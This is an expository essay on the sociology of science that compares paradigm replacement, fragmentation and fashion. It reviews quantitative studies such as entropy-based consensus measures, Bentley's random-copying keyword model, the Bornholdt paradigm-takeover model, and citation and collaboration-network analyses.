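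Variety can also protect a field against its own mistakes. According to Gholson and Barker, the cognitive approach to learning made little progress for about twenty years before its revival around 1960. Relativity research stagnated in the 1940s and 1950s, until radio astronomers discovered objects such as quasars and pulsars, which gave theorists new work. Researchers who judged either approach only by its recent results would have dropped it too early.

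These are good arguments for keeping several approaches, but they do not justify division in a field whose groups give conflicting answers to the same question and never find out which is right. Kuhn was defending specialties that each have their own area of knowledge. Relativity and quantum physics rest on incompatible assumptions, but physicists have moved ideas between them. Paul Dirac, for example, arrived at his 1928 theory of the electron by requiring quantum theory to satisfy relativity.

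Laudan proposed comparing traditions by how effectively their theories solve problems over time. He thought it rational to pursue the tradition with the highest rate of progress. *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (1978), a commentary on his book, points out that this requires counting and weighing solved problems. That is awkward when each tradition has its own ranking of which problems matter, since two groups can both come out ahead by their own count. In *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, von Eckardt (1990) criticised Laudan's rule for choosing a tradition, focusing particularly on cognitive science, where people disagreed about whether the tradition was worth pursuing.

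A less ambitious test avoids ranking the traditions. The first step is to check whether each group solves problems that it could not solve before, by standards it set in advance. If a group does not, the pluralist has little to defend. The second step is to take a question that two groups both claim to answer and see how one responded when the other reported a result. It may have repeated the experiment, adopted the measure or tried to explain the finding away, as Spence did with the circles. Any of these responses would support the pluralist. If groups usually ignored each other's results, the critics have the better case, even if every group is productive by its own standards.

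### Measuring consensus from language

Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, tried to measure how far whole disciplines have a paradigm. They reasoned that researchers who agree on theories and methods will concentrate on a common vocabulary. These researchers should also make discoveries quickly because they spend less time reopening old debates, so new terms should come and go at the edges of the field.

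They took titles and abstracts from the Web of Science, a large database of publications, for physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics, psychology, economics, sociology and political science. They randomly sampled 5 per cent of the articles in each discipline from 1991 to 2011, a total of 167,959, and divided these into seven three-year periods.

The consensus measure uses Shannon entropy, which is high when writers spread their usage evenly over many words and low when they concentrate on a few:

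$$\text{consensus} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_w p_w \log p_w}{\log V}$$

Here $p_w$ is word $w$'s share of the text, and $V$ is the number of different words. The denominator is the highest entropy possible with that vocabulary. If a discipline used only four words, all equally often, its score would be 0. If one word made up 70 per cent of the text and the others 10 per cent each, the score would be about 0.32.

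The measure of rapid discovery compares the vocabularies of two consecutive periods:

$$\text{rapid discovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of words found in both periods}}{\sqrt{V_1 V_2}}$$

$V_1$ and $V_2$ are the numbers of different words in each period. If each period had 5,000 different words and the two shared 3,000, the score would be 0.4. A word counts the same whether it occurs once or a thousand times, so the measure mostly reflects turnover among rare words.

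Evans and colleagues added a third measure, stability at the core, which compares the same periods but gives more weight to frequent words. They expected a discipline with a paradigm to score high on all three measures, with a steady central vocabulary and rapid turnover in the rest.

On average, the natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences on every measure. The consensus scores broadly matched the usual ranking from "hard" to "soft", with economics and psychology above sociology and political science. The order for stability was physics, chemistry, mathematics, economics, biology, psychology, sociology and political science. The position of economics was unexpected, and Evans and colleagues thought it might reflect the field's growing use of mathematical models.

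The results for rapid discovery matched the usual ranking of fields less closely. Chemistry scored highest, and biology also scored above physics. Among the social sciences, sociology and political science had more turnover than economics and psychology. This may be because new words do not always mean new discoveries. Chemists name many compounds, for instance, and a compound may appear in one period's sample but not the next.

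Differences in sample size are another reason for caution. In 2009–11 the physics sample contained about 983,000 words and the political science sample about 60,000. Larger samples give steadier word counts, which makes consecutive periods look more alike. They also pick up more rare words, which tends to raise the consensus score. Physics and chemistry had the largest samples and the highest stability, while sociology and political science had the smallest samples and the lowest stability. But biology was less stable than economics despite having about one and a half times as much text over the whole period, so size cannot explain everything. Evans and colleagues also got similar results with broader samples of each discipline.

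Words can change meaning or have several meanings at once, as "culture" does in biology and sociology. Evans and colleagues expected the surrounding words to reveal most such differences, and their results hardly changed when they analysed pairs of words instead of single ones. They also suggested, but did not test, that a paradigm shift might appear as high consensus in two periods with low stability between them, because researchers would concentrate on a few terms in each period but the terms would be different.

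Fragmentation is hard to diagnose mainly because each discipline receives a single consensus score. If Kuhn was right that every specialty has its own lexicon, a discipline full of productive specialties could score as low as one whose groups give conflicting answers to the same questions. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure each group's vocabulary separately, then check whether groups that claim to study the same problem ever use each other's results.

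## What counts as fashion

An idea is a fashion when people take it up more for imitation, prestige or novelty than for the problems it solves. A fashion can fill journals and conferences as quickly as a revolution can. Because the difference lies in people's reasons, a graph of an idea's popularity cannot show whether it was a fashion. Researchers have had to look for indirect signs, such as how vocabulary changes when authors copy each other, or how far an idea spreads beyond the group that started it.

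### Barber's seven sources of change

The sociologist Bernard Barber complained in a mid-1960s essay, *The functions and dysfunctions of "fashion" in science*, that scientists used the word "fashion" without explaining anything. One scientist had told an interviewer about biochemical work from 1942 that came into wide use only after a researcher in California picked it up in the 1950s. When the interviewer asked why people had neglected it for so long, the scientist guessed that it was "just science following fashion".

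Others used the word "fashion" to attack research. When research on small groups grew quickly in sociology and social psychology, a critic who preferred large political and economic questions attributed the growth to fear of those questions. The critic gave no evidence that social scientists were neglecting the large questions, and ignored the new concepts and methods that had made small groups easier to study.

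Barber thought these complaints had only one thing in common, which was that something had changed. He therefore asked what brings people into a field, and listed seven sources that usually work in combination:

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| New ideas | Theories of the magnetic field around a wire, from about 1820 |
| New methods | The electron microscope |
| New access to data | Rockets that carry instruments into space |
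| New recruits | Doctoral students in search of a thesis topic |
| New funds | A US oceanography budget that grew from $10 million to $123 million in about ten years |
| New posts | Chairs of physiology in nineteenth-century Germany |
| Social problems | Cancer, mental illness, the race to the moon |

The German chairs show how one of these sources can produce a rise and fall almost by itself. Between 1855 and 1874, 26 scientists got their first chairs in physiology. Many kept them for thirty or forty years, so only nine more scholars got one in the next two decades. Ambitious researchers turned to subjects such as hygiene, which went from one chair in 1873 to 19 in 1900. Discoveries in physiology rose from 168 in the twenty years before the boom to 321 during it, then fell to 232. A shortage of jobs explains this decline without any failure of physiology's ideas, although on a graph the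 rise and fall looks like a fashion.

Barber thought fashion did harm when researchers gave up their originality and independence, or when talent and money left fields where there was still more to discover. Young scientists may also train so narrowly that their skills become obsolete along with the field. But following others into a promising area can take more independence than staying in an exhausted one. A crowd of researchers also gets a lot of useful work done, and the excitement is good for morale. Barber knew no way to weigh these harms and benefits against each other, and thought this explained why scientists have mixed feelings about fashion. They call a field "hot" if they see only benefits in the change, and fashionable if they see some harm.

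He concluded that people should stop applying the word "fashion" to science and instead discuss the types, rates, sources and effects of change. Most of his seven sources of change are respectable reasons for joining a field. But his list, which he admitted was incomplete, omits imitation and prestige, so giving up the word would hide the cases that "fashion" describes best.

In Barber's own case study, of medical sociology, researchers' stated reasons for joining the field cannot rule out imitation. A 1951 survey of the field mentioned only four studies, but ten years later the American Sociological Association's section for the subject had 738 members. When a 1957 survey asked researchers why they had joined, 62 per cent chose the opportunity to apply and develop behavioural science, 39 per cent human welfare, 24 per cent professional opportunities and 15 per cent research funds. Few people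 would say that they joined because everyone else was joining.

### Definitions before data

Much of the later research on fashion comes from management studies. In *Necessary conditions for the study of fads and fashions in science*, Eric Abrahamson (2009) insisted that any such study must state clearly what defines science, what defines a scientific fad or fashion, and what might make one more likely. He was responding to an article by William Starbuck on "never-ending faddishness" in the behavioural and social sciences.

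Without the first definition, a critic can cite any short-lived idea as evidence that science is faddish, and a defender can reply that the idea was never science. Without the second, every idea that loses popularity counts as a fashion, including those that later work refuted or absorbed. In *Theories of (management?) fashion*, Rüling similarly complains that much management research relies on common-sense notions of fashion.

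*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) described fashions among managers as short-lived collective beliefs spread by "fashion setters". *Employee-management Techniques* (Abrahamson and Eisenman, 2008) distinguished these from fads, which arise when several forces happen to coincide. The language people use may also reveal a fashion. *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson and Fairchild, 1999) found emotional, poorly reasoned enthusiasm while a technique was becoming popular, and calmer, more qualified discussion while it was declining. Early enthusiasm is weak evidence of fashion, since successful paradigms attract it too. Whether people keep using an idea after the enthusiasm fades is more informative.

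Scholars have applied the same theory to academic research. *Fashion waves in information systems research and practice* (2009) used publication records to identify such waves in information systems. *Fashion in organization theory* (Bort and Kieser, 2011) analysed how theoretical concepts spread among organisation researchers. Researchers in such a field have good reason to use a popular concept, because using it shows that they belong to an accepted school, and changing it slightly is enough to claim some originality.

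A study of this kind can compare concepts that spread widely with concepts that did not. But even if it finds that famous authors' concepts spread further, the reason could be that famous authors choose better concepts. A convincing test would need a separate measure of how much each concept explains.

Researchers can also assume what they need to show. *Management knowledge in the mirror* quotes a critic, Clark, who observed that research on management fashion mostly tries to explain why managers like ideas that the researchers already consider fundamentally flawed. Studies that start from this assumption can't be used as evidence that the ideas are flawed.

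### When a rush makes sense

One of Barber's examples is the physicist I. I. Rabi, who studied with Otto Stern in Hamburg and then developed new ideas and methods for working with molecular beams. Independent laboratories soon took them up, the work spread to neighbouring parts of physics, and many outstanding physicists joined in. This looks like a justified rush, in which many researchers take up a method because it works, though some people might have called it a fashion.

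*Better nanoscience through open, collaborative, and critical discussions* describes a much less productive crowd. Researchers published thousands of articles on improving graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, as a catalyst. They kept renewing their promises but gained little understanding and did not improve graphene's technological performance. Both crowds could produce an impressive publication count, but they differed in whether later researchers could do things that earlier ones could not.

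Imitation can also help a good idea win. *The Underlying Social Dynamics of Paradigm Shifts* presents a model in which scientists search for a better paradigm and may take their colleagues' experience into account. A shift to the better paradigm is most likely when they give this experience a small positive weight. Supporters of the old paradigm still hold others back somewhat, but pioneers who have found a better one can persuade others to follow.

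How much the followers check for themselves therefore matters more than whether they follow. If ten laboratories each test a method before adopting it, even the tenth adoption adds to the evidence, but if nine of them simply trusted the first, their adoptions add little. Duede and Evans (2024) similarly argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that scientists who share data, methods and collaborators understand and trust each other's work better, but that their agreement then adds less to collective certainty.

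A crowd may also form because somebody organised it. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) treats organised movements as one of the main ways fields change. A deliberate campaign is therefore not enough to show that an idea was a fashion, since people also campaign for good ideas.

### Random copying

R. Alexander Bentley (2008), in *Random Drift versus Selection in Academic Vocabulary*, looked for fashion in the words that authors use to label their articles. He borrowed a model from population genetics, in which a gene can become common by luck even if it gives no advantage. For keywords, it works as follows:

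1. A group of $N$ authors each use one keyword.
2. A new group of $N$ authors replaces them. Most of the new authors pick someone from the old group at random and copy that person's keyword.
3. A small fraction of the new authors, $\mu$, invent a keyword instead.
4. The next group copies from this one in the same way, and so on.

Authors in the model choose keywords by copying random people, so a word that 10 per cent of the old group used has a 10 per cent chance of being chosen each time someone copies. The model treats all keywords as equally good, and a word's popularity changes only through luck in the copying. Bentley derived three predictions from this.

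The first concerns how much a word's popularity should vary. If $\nu$ is the share of authors who use it, the variance from one group to the next is

$$V = \frac{\nu(1-\nu)}{N}$$

If 10 per cent of 1,000 authors use a word, the standard deviation is just under one percentage point, so the next group's share will usually be between 9 and 11 per cent. For less common words, the ratio $NV/\nu$ should be close to 1. A much higher ratio means the word's popularity is changing more than chance would explain.

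The second prediction is that a few words will be very common and most will be rare. When people rarely invent new words, the distribution should follow a power law, in which the number of words falls by a constant factor each time the frequency doubles.

The third prediction concerns turnover, the fraction of a list of the most popular words that changes with each new group. Bentley gives it as approximately

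$$z \approx \sqrt{\mu}$$

If 4 per cent of authors invent a word, about 20 per cent of the list should change each time, or two words in a top ten. The number of authors should make little difference.

Random copying cannot easily explain why a word's use rises steadily for years or why the list of most-used words stops changing. Bentley interprets these patterns as signs of selection, meaning that authors prefer certain words for some reason. The most obvious reason is that the words describe something real and relevant.

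If authors deliberately choose the most common word because it is popular, it becomes even more common than the random-copying model predicts. If they avoid words that have become too common, the most popular words end up closer in frequency. Both patterns depart from the model, but both could be fashions, so rejecting the model does not show that an idea succeeded on its merits.

### What the keywords showed

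Bentley chose four influential works and treated the articles citing each one as a paradigm, a much looser use of the word than Kuhn's. The two from physics were Witten and Sander's 1981 paper on how particles clump together and Barabási and Albert's 1999 paper on networks. The two from social science were Pierre Bourdieu's 1977 book on social practice and Nahapiet and Ghoshal's 1998 article on social capital. He used the Web of Science to collect the words in the citing articles' titles and author-chosen keywords. The percentages and ratios below are averages for 2002–06.

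| Work cited | New words each year | Turnover in the top five words | Average $NV/\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourdieu, 1977 | 21% | Continued | 1.25 |
| Witten and Sander, 1981 | 16% | Almost stopped | 1.36 |
| Nahapiet and Ghoshal, 1998 | 28% | Continued | 2.26 |
| Barabási and Albert, 1999 | 23% | Almost stopped | 2.33 |

The top words in the two physics groups became stable, while new words kept entering the top five in the social science groups, even decades after Bourdieu's book. Bentley concluded that the social science vocabularies looked more like the result of random copying.

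The other results are less clear. The variance ratio separates the newer groups from the older ones but barely separates physics from social science. In the Barabási and Albert group, "complex" doubled in frequency between 2002 and 2006, far more than chance would produce. But "networks" also declined steadily as "network" became more common, a change from plural to singular that hardly counts as a scientific advance.

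Some of the contrast may come from publishing rules. Bentley points out that many physics journals make authors choose keywords from a fixed list, which would limit turnover regardless of what the authors thought. The invention rates were also much higher than the 5 per cent or less in earlier simulations. The formula implies that, at an invention rate of 21 per cent, almost half of the top five should change every year. Bentley compared the groups by whether turnover stopped, but did not report whether its speed matched the formula.

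Even a good fit to random copying would not prove that an idea is empty, because the model assumes that the alternatives are equally good, not that they are worthless. If a real effect has two equally clear names, luck may decide which name wins while researchers' understanding of the effect improves. A keyword can also be short-lived without being a fashion. *TELS*, a study of keywords in social science articles in the journal PNAS from 1990 to 2021, found that most were short-lived and only a few had lasting effects.

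The tests can also miss selection. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* reviews Bentley's keyword research along with similar work on first names and dog breeds. It reports that several other processes can produce the same distributions as random copying, and that names and breeds no longer fit the model when researchers look at other statistics. The biologist Armand Leroi and his co-authors titled their letter on such models *Neutral Theory is a tool that should be wielded with care* (Leroi, Lambert and colleagues, 2021).

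### Takeovers from imitation alone

Random copying mostly makes ideas wander up and down in popularity. Three physicists, Bornholdt, Jensen and Sneppen (2011), in *Emergence and Decline of Scientific Paradigms*, built a model of something closer to a revolution, in which paradigms rise quickly, decline slowly and give way to new ones. Kondratiuk, Siudem and Hołyst (2011), in *Analytical approach to model of scientific revolutions*, later worked out much of its mathematics. Its rules are simple:

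1. Each person in a network holds one idea.
2. At each step, the model picks a random person and one of that person's neighbours.
3. If the person has never held the neighbour's idea, they adopt it with a probability equal to its share of the whole community.
4. At each step there is also a small probability, $\alpha$, that a random person switches to an idea nobody has held before.

Nothing in these rules makes one idea better than another. When new ideas are rare, everyone holds the same idea for an average of about $1/\alpha$ steps. Then a new one appears and spreads, slowly at first. If everyone can influence everyone else, the probability that an idea with $n$ followers gains another in a given step is approximately

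$$W_n = \frac{n^2(N-n)}{N^3}$$

At each step, an idea with one follower in a community of 100 people has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of gaining a second. With 50 followers, its chance of gaining another is about 1 in 8. An observer would see a long calm followed by a sudden takeover, much like Kuhn's revolutions but without any anomalies or arguments.

The new idea wins because nobody can return to an idea they have given up. Everyone who adopts the new idea has already held the old one, so its following can only grow unless a third idea appears. *Scale-free identity* (2024) interprets the model as showing that forgetting old ideas is crucial for new paradigms.

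Where an idea starts can greatly affect how fast it spreads. Suppose one central person has links to all 99 others, who have no links to each other. The results of Kondratiuk and colleagues imply that an idea that starts with the central person takes over in about 1,000 steps on average. If the same idea starts with anyone else, it takes about a million steps, nearly all of them spent waiting for the central person to adopt it. An idea can therefore spread quickly because of who had it first, even if it is no better than its rivals.

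When innovation is more frequent, many small groups of followers compete at once. *Phase transitions in Paradigm models* (Chae, Yook and Kim, 2013) describes repeated sudden rises and slow declines in the model's orderly state. Bornholdt called the model extremely simplified and said that it "does not deal with right and wrong" (Zyga, 2011, *Model shows how scientific paradigms rise and fall*).

The model shows that imitation could produce a takeover, but because imitation is one of its assumptions, it cannot show that any real takeover happened this way. The model includes nothing like the sea-floor evidence that persuaded geologists to accept continental drift.

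Wittenberg and Sterman (1993), in *Competition and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution*, simulated competing paradigms that differed in strength. Circumstances at a paradigm's launch largely determined whether it became dominant. Among those that survived this phase, stronger paradigms lasted longer, though early circumstances affected this too. A later account of the model, *Path dependence, competition, and succession in the dynamics of scientific revolution*, reports that a paradigm's explanatory power was only weakly related to its chance of success. If real fields behave similarly, we can infer little about an idea's quality from its rise and somewhat more from its survival.

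### Subfields that collapse

*Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2025) studies ideas that failed to survive. It compares popular but fragile research to a financial bubble, in which people push an asset's price far above its value until they lose confidence.

They began with 28,504 articles by elite biomedical scientists. For each one, they used PubMed, a medical literature database, to find closely related articles and treated the result as a subfield. The subfields contained nearly 1.9 million papers, which had received more than 80 million citations.

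To find collapses, Kang and colleagues compared each year's citations to a subfield with the number two years earlier. They standardised the difference against that subfield's own history so that large and small subfields were comparable. They counted a drop as a collapse if it was in the lowest 0.5 per cent of all such differences and the later changes were also negative on average. By this definition, 4,480 subfields, or 15.7 per cent, had collapsed. These subfields had also received more citations than expected before the drop, which fits the comparison with a bubble.

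Kang and colleagues predicted that a subfield would be more likely to collapse if its ideas had not spread far. They built two maps of the literature, a scientific one from articles' subject headings and a social one from their authors. Articles are close together on the scientific map if they deal with related subjects, and on the social map if their authors belong to the same network of collaborators. Kang and colleagues measured the spread of ideas, or diffusion, as the average distance between a subfield's articles and the papers citing them over two years.

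Two papers illustrate the measure. In 2002, Piero Anversa's group reported evidence that the heart contains stem cells that might repair it. The paper received 55 per cent of its 887 citations within five years, and later citations came from groups and subfields no more distant than the early ones. Other researchers could not replicate the group's early work on heart regeneration, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers over false or fabricated data. A 2000 paper on cancer immunotherapy received only 12 per cent of its 2,469 citations in its first five years, but increasingly distant groups and subfields took it up. Its co-author Tasuku Honjo shared a Nobel Prize in 2018.

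The pattern held across the larger sample. Twenty years after the founding article, 90.9 per cent of subfields in the top tenth for social diffusion had avoided a collapse, compared with 77.5 per cent in the bottom tenth. A fall in social diffusion from one standard deviation above the average to one below raised the odds of a collapse by 74 per cent, after adjustment for factors such as a subfield's size, growth, citations and retractions. The estimate for scientific diffusion implies an increase of about 50 per cent.

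Kang and colleagues suggest that social distance matters more because outsiders may lack the assumptions, methods and even equipment that a close-knit group shares, and so have trouble repeating its results. By contrast, a finding can be sound but useful only within its own topic, as when a breast cancer treatment works well but doesn't help with heart disease. Subfields were also more likely to collapse where elite scientists had written a larger share of the papers, and those that collapsed produced fewer clinical applications.

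These results support treating limited diffusion as a warning sign, but citations can also collapse because researchers have solved the problem or found a better method. Limited diffusion, too, can have causes other than fashion. Marginal Revolution's *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that new ideas have spread less beyond their home fields over the past four decades, and that research with more technical language tends to spread less widely. Kang and colleagues compared subfields of the same age in the same year, so the general decline cannot explain their result, but differences in how technical the subfields are might explain part of it. Their sample also includes only biomedical subfields that grew around the work of elite scientists. In another field, limited diffusion would be more convincing evidence of fashion alongside other signs, such as failed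 replications.

Funding responds slowly to a collapse. More than 80 per cent of the collapsed subfields still had papers acknowledging new grants afterwards, and the median number of such grants by the end of 2019 was six. Researchers who published in a subfield close to its collapse produced fewer papers over the next five and ten years than those who had entered earlier. Joining a bubble late may have reduced their output, or the early entrants may have had more established careers. Comparing early and late entrants in subfields that did not collapse would help to separate the two explanations.

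## Which evidence tells the three apart

Many observations about a contested field fit more than one diagnosis. A steep rise in papers, for example, is normal early in both a paradigm replacement and a fashion. An observation helps only if it is likelier under one diagnosis than another. The table lists seven signs that can meet this standard once a dispute has run for some years. The entries follow from the definitions of the three changes, and some have better evidence than others.

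| Sign | Paradigm replacement | Fragmentation | Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older approach's share of the field | Falls close to zero and stays there | Levels off | Dips, then recovers or yields to the next novelty |
| Citation between groups | Frequent during the contest, until one side has almost gone | Rare for decades | Frequent for a few years, mostly of a few founding papers |
| Problems the older approach recognised | The new approach solves some of them | Each group solves its own | Few solutions |
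| Newcomers | Nearly all join the new approach, year after year | Each group trains its own | Rush in, then stop coming |
| Established researchers | Many convert and give up earlier positions | Few switch | Many adopt the vocabulary, few change their methods |
| Textbooks | Teach the new approach as the basis of the subject | Give each school a chapter, or each school has its own book | Add a topic and drop it an edition or two later |
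| Loss of funding or leading figures | Others carry on the work | Each group carries on separately | Work collapses |

### Shares and citations

The older approach's share of new papers, posts and students is the most direct sign of replacement, but it takes years to become informative. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted papers on polywater, a supposed new form of water, and cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen in a simple tabletop experiment. Other scientists failed to confirm either discovery. Major journals published 14 papers on polywater in 1968, 94 in 1971 and 4 in 1974. For cold fusion, the count was 179 in 1989, the year of the announcement, then 239 in 1990, 79 in 1992 and 17 in 2001.

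Ackermann tested six supposed indicators of such failures and found four in both polywater and cold fusion: a few founding papers started the rush, the number of authors rose and fell steeply, the number of papers did the same, and several disciplines took part. But Ackermann compared these cases with science as a whole, not with discoveries that lasted, and a successful discovery such as high-temperature superconductivity can begin with the same kind of rush. Only the steep fall distinguishes the failures from the successes, and it comes too late to help anyone deciding whether to join. Kang and colleagues found that ideas with limited spread are more likely to collapse, but wide spread does not guarantee survival, since polywater and cold fusion reached several disciplines quickly and still collapsed.

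Citations between groups can show whether a division is closing. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman divided the papers on a disputed question into communities according to which papers cite which, then measured how much these divisions mattered to the whole citation network. The divisions mattered less as scientists came to agree, for instance, that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not.

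The method also distinguishes kinds of dispute. *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman's later reply to critics, describes a "spiral" pattern in climate research, where recent answers quickly led to new questions. Smoking research in the 1950s had a "cyclical" pattern and kept returning to old questions. Research on autism and vaccines was "flat", because scientists were answering irrelevant criticism from outside.

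Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that the method treats every citation as support and a lack of citations as disagreement. This matters for diagnosing fragmentation because separate specialties have little reason to cite each other, while rivals like Spence and the Gestalt psychologists cite each other to disagree. Telling these cases apart requires reading a sample of the citations.

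### Solved problems and textbooks

Probably the best single sign of replacement rather than fashion is that the new idea solves a problem the older side already considered important. Supporters of a fashionable idea can choose problems that make it look good, so a problem their opponents were working on before it arrived is a better test. The evidence is stronger if the opponents accept the solution. Runcorn's conversion to continental drift, for example, was stronger evidence than another paper by someone who had always believed in it.

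This sign is less useful for ruling out fragmentation, because the groups may disagree about which problems matter. An observer can at best check what each group wrote about the problem before anyone solved it.

Textbooks show what a field considers settled, which is why Cohen included them among his tests. Evans and colleagues describe a 1983 study in which the sociologist Stephen Cole found agreement in the knowledge that undergraduate textbooks contain. At the research frontier, where he examined reviewers' judgements and citations, he found few differences between the "hardest" and "softest" disciplines. If he was right, disputes over the latest results are normal even in physics, and someone who reads only current journals will find too little agreement in every field. Textbooks can also suggest too much agreement, because they change slowly and a single author's preference can decide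 what goes into them.

### Newcomers, converts and the loss of leaders

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) reports that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept paradigm-changing ideas. Likewise, in the chemical revolution, most of Lavoisier's contemporaries accepted his theory within about a decade. This evidence counts against Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If he were right, conversions would be rare and a replacement would depend almost entirely on newcomers.

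Conversions are therefore worth looking for when the researcher gives something up, such as a method used for twenty years, rather than just adding a popular term to a grant application.

Azoulay and colleagues tested Planck's idea on ordinary biomedical research. From a list of 12,935 elite life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They took the papers each star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. For each paper, they collected the articles most similar to it in subject headings, titles and abstracts, and treated these as a subfield. The method does not use citations or co-authorship, so it does not favour the star's friends. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 subfields of similar stars who were still alive.

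After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by outsiders, who had never worked with the star, rose by 8.6 per cent, and after five years this increase fully made up for the co-authors' decline. Outsiders' papers that later ranked among the most-cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, while those in the least-cited quarter did not increase. Most of the additional authors were new to the subfield but not necessarily new to science. They worked on its central topics, but the growth came from papers that cited none of its earlier literature.

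Recruitment and citations alone don't distinguish these subfields from cases of replacement. Azoulay and colleagues also used an index of disruption, based on whether later papers that build on a new work still cite its predecessors, and found no radical break. They suggest that the new papers reflect many small revolutions, in which new ideas gain ground without necessarily displacing earlier approaches. An influx of outsiders is thus weak evidence of paradigm replacement unless the older approach also declines.

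The study also gives a reason not to dismiss a new approach just because few people have joined it. The stars rarely had formal power to keep outsiders away. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. But the influx was concentrated in the subfields of the most eminent stars, which suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge them. It also tended to be smaller where the star's co-authors held influential positions, although many of these differences could be due to chance.

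Total output in the subfields changed little after they lost their leaders, with an estimated rise of 5.2 per cent that may be chance. Counting only the star's collaborators would have shown a decline. In a fashion that depended on the star's prestige, outsiders would probably leave too, but the study did not compare fashionable subfields with others. Its results may not apply to fields such as particle physics, where access to expensive equipment affects who can take over.

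Funding is a slower test because grants often continue after interest has gone, as Kang and colleagues found in collapsed subfields. A fashion may also not end completely. Cold fusion still produced 20 publications in 2001, twelve years after it was announced. Because a fashion can leave behind a small, isolated group, the right diagnosis may change over time.

### How collaboration networks join up

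Researchers who share concepts and techniques can work together more easily, so a lasting field should leave traces in its co-authorships. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, looked for these traces in eight fields. Seven were active areas of research, such as string theory, quantum computing, carbon nanotubes and prions (the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease). The eighth was cold fusion, which they chose as a classic example of "pathological" science.

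They drew a network for each field in which every author is a point and a line links any two authors who have published together. A new field begins with many small, separate clusters. In a successful field, these then join into a giant component, a single connected group of most of the authors. Cold fusion never reached this stage. A project report on the same research, *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008), counts 871 cold fusion papers by 1,637 authors, more of each than in its H5N1 bird flu database.

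The report also measures whether collaboration becomes denser as a field grows. The number of links follows the rule

$$\text{links} = A \times (\text{authors})^{\alpha}$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each field. If $\alpha = 1$, the average number of links per author stays the same as the field grows. If $\alpha$ is larger, the average increases, and doubling the number of authors multiplies it by $2^{\alpha-1}$. Cosmological inflation, a theory of the very early universe, had an $\alpha$ of 1.38, so each doubling gave its authors about 30 per cent more links. For prion research, with 1.12, the increase was about 9 per cent. Cold fusion had an $\alpha$ of 0.99, which means that more people joined without the field becoming any more connected.

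Author counts alone would not reveal this. In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015), the giant component began to form at about 61 authors in prion research, 915 in string theory and 6,285 in sustainability science. A network of a thousand authors may therefore be well past the change or far short of it.

The contrast with cold fusion is suggestive, but cold fusion is a single failure, and the researchers knew how it had ended when they chose it. Bird flu research barely became denser either, with an $\alpha$ of 1.05. Bettencourt and Kaiser thought this was because public fear of a pandemic, rather than new concepts or techniques, had driven the field's growth. They also accept that joining up is probably necessary for a breakthrough but not sufficient, since huge collections of patents or papers can join up without being one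 field.

*Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (Citron and Way, 2018) reports a broader test, which used software to sort 189,000 physics papers from an online preprint repository into 50 topics by their wording. The papers' authors formed a dense network in 22 topics, only a loose one in 17, and hardly joined at all in 9. Citron and Way warn that a topic without a dense network may still be well established, because researchers in some fields seldom collaborate outside their own group. The result also depends on how long a link counts. The earlier studies kept every link permanently, but when Citron and Way removed links that authors had not renewed within two or five years, giant components formed much more slowly or not at all.

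A connected network is thus some evidence against an early collapse, but it does not distinguish replacement from fragmentation. To tell those two apart, an observer would have to map the whole contested field and check whether its clusters match the rival schools. If the field has fragmented, each school should form its own cluster with few links to the others, and those links should remain few as students move between laboratories.

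### Errors that can reverse a diagnosis

The most common error is probably to confuse counts with shares. Suppose an older approach produces 200 of a field's 400 papers in one year and 300 of its 1,500 papers ten years later. Its supporters can truthfully say their output has grown by half, although their share has fallen from 50 to 20 per cent. The star study could have gone wrong in a similar way. The raw number of papers by outsiders fell after the deaths, but more slowly than in the comparison subfields, and the 8.6 per cent "rise" is the difference between the two declines.

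Growth can distort subtler measures too. In 1970 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed an index based on how quickly a field's citations go out of date, which seemed to rank disciplines by how firmly each had settled on a paradigm. According to Evans and colleagues, later researchers showed that the index mainly reflected how fast each literature was growing, because in a fast-growing field a larger share of the papers available to cite are recent.

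Specialist journals are poor samples of a whole field, because a journal founded to publish one approach will keep publishing it even if few people elsewhere are interested. In Ackermann's figures, the apparent trend in interest depends on which journals are counted. Between 1989 and 1990, cold fusion papers in multidisciplinary journals fell from 33 to 12, while those in journals of nuclear science and technology rose from about 28 to 118.

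The choice of database or search terms can have a similar effect. When Citron and Way repeated their analysis with a database that covers experimental work better, ten topics that had looked poorly connected formed large networks. Bettencourt and Kaiser's 2008 report lists 30,521 publications on carbon nanotubes up to 2005, whereas their 2015 paper lists 13,500 up to 2011, presumably because they defined the subject differently.

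Labels also change. Some researchers continued cold fusion work under names such as "low energy nuclear reactions", so a search for the original term would exaggerate the decline. When authors attach a popular new label to work they were already doing, a takeover looks larger than it is. Bentley's test for random copying has the same weakness because it tracks words, not what authors mean by them. It is safer to define an approach by its methods and check a few papers from each period by hand.

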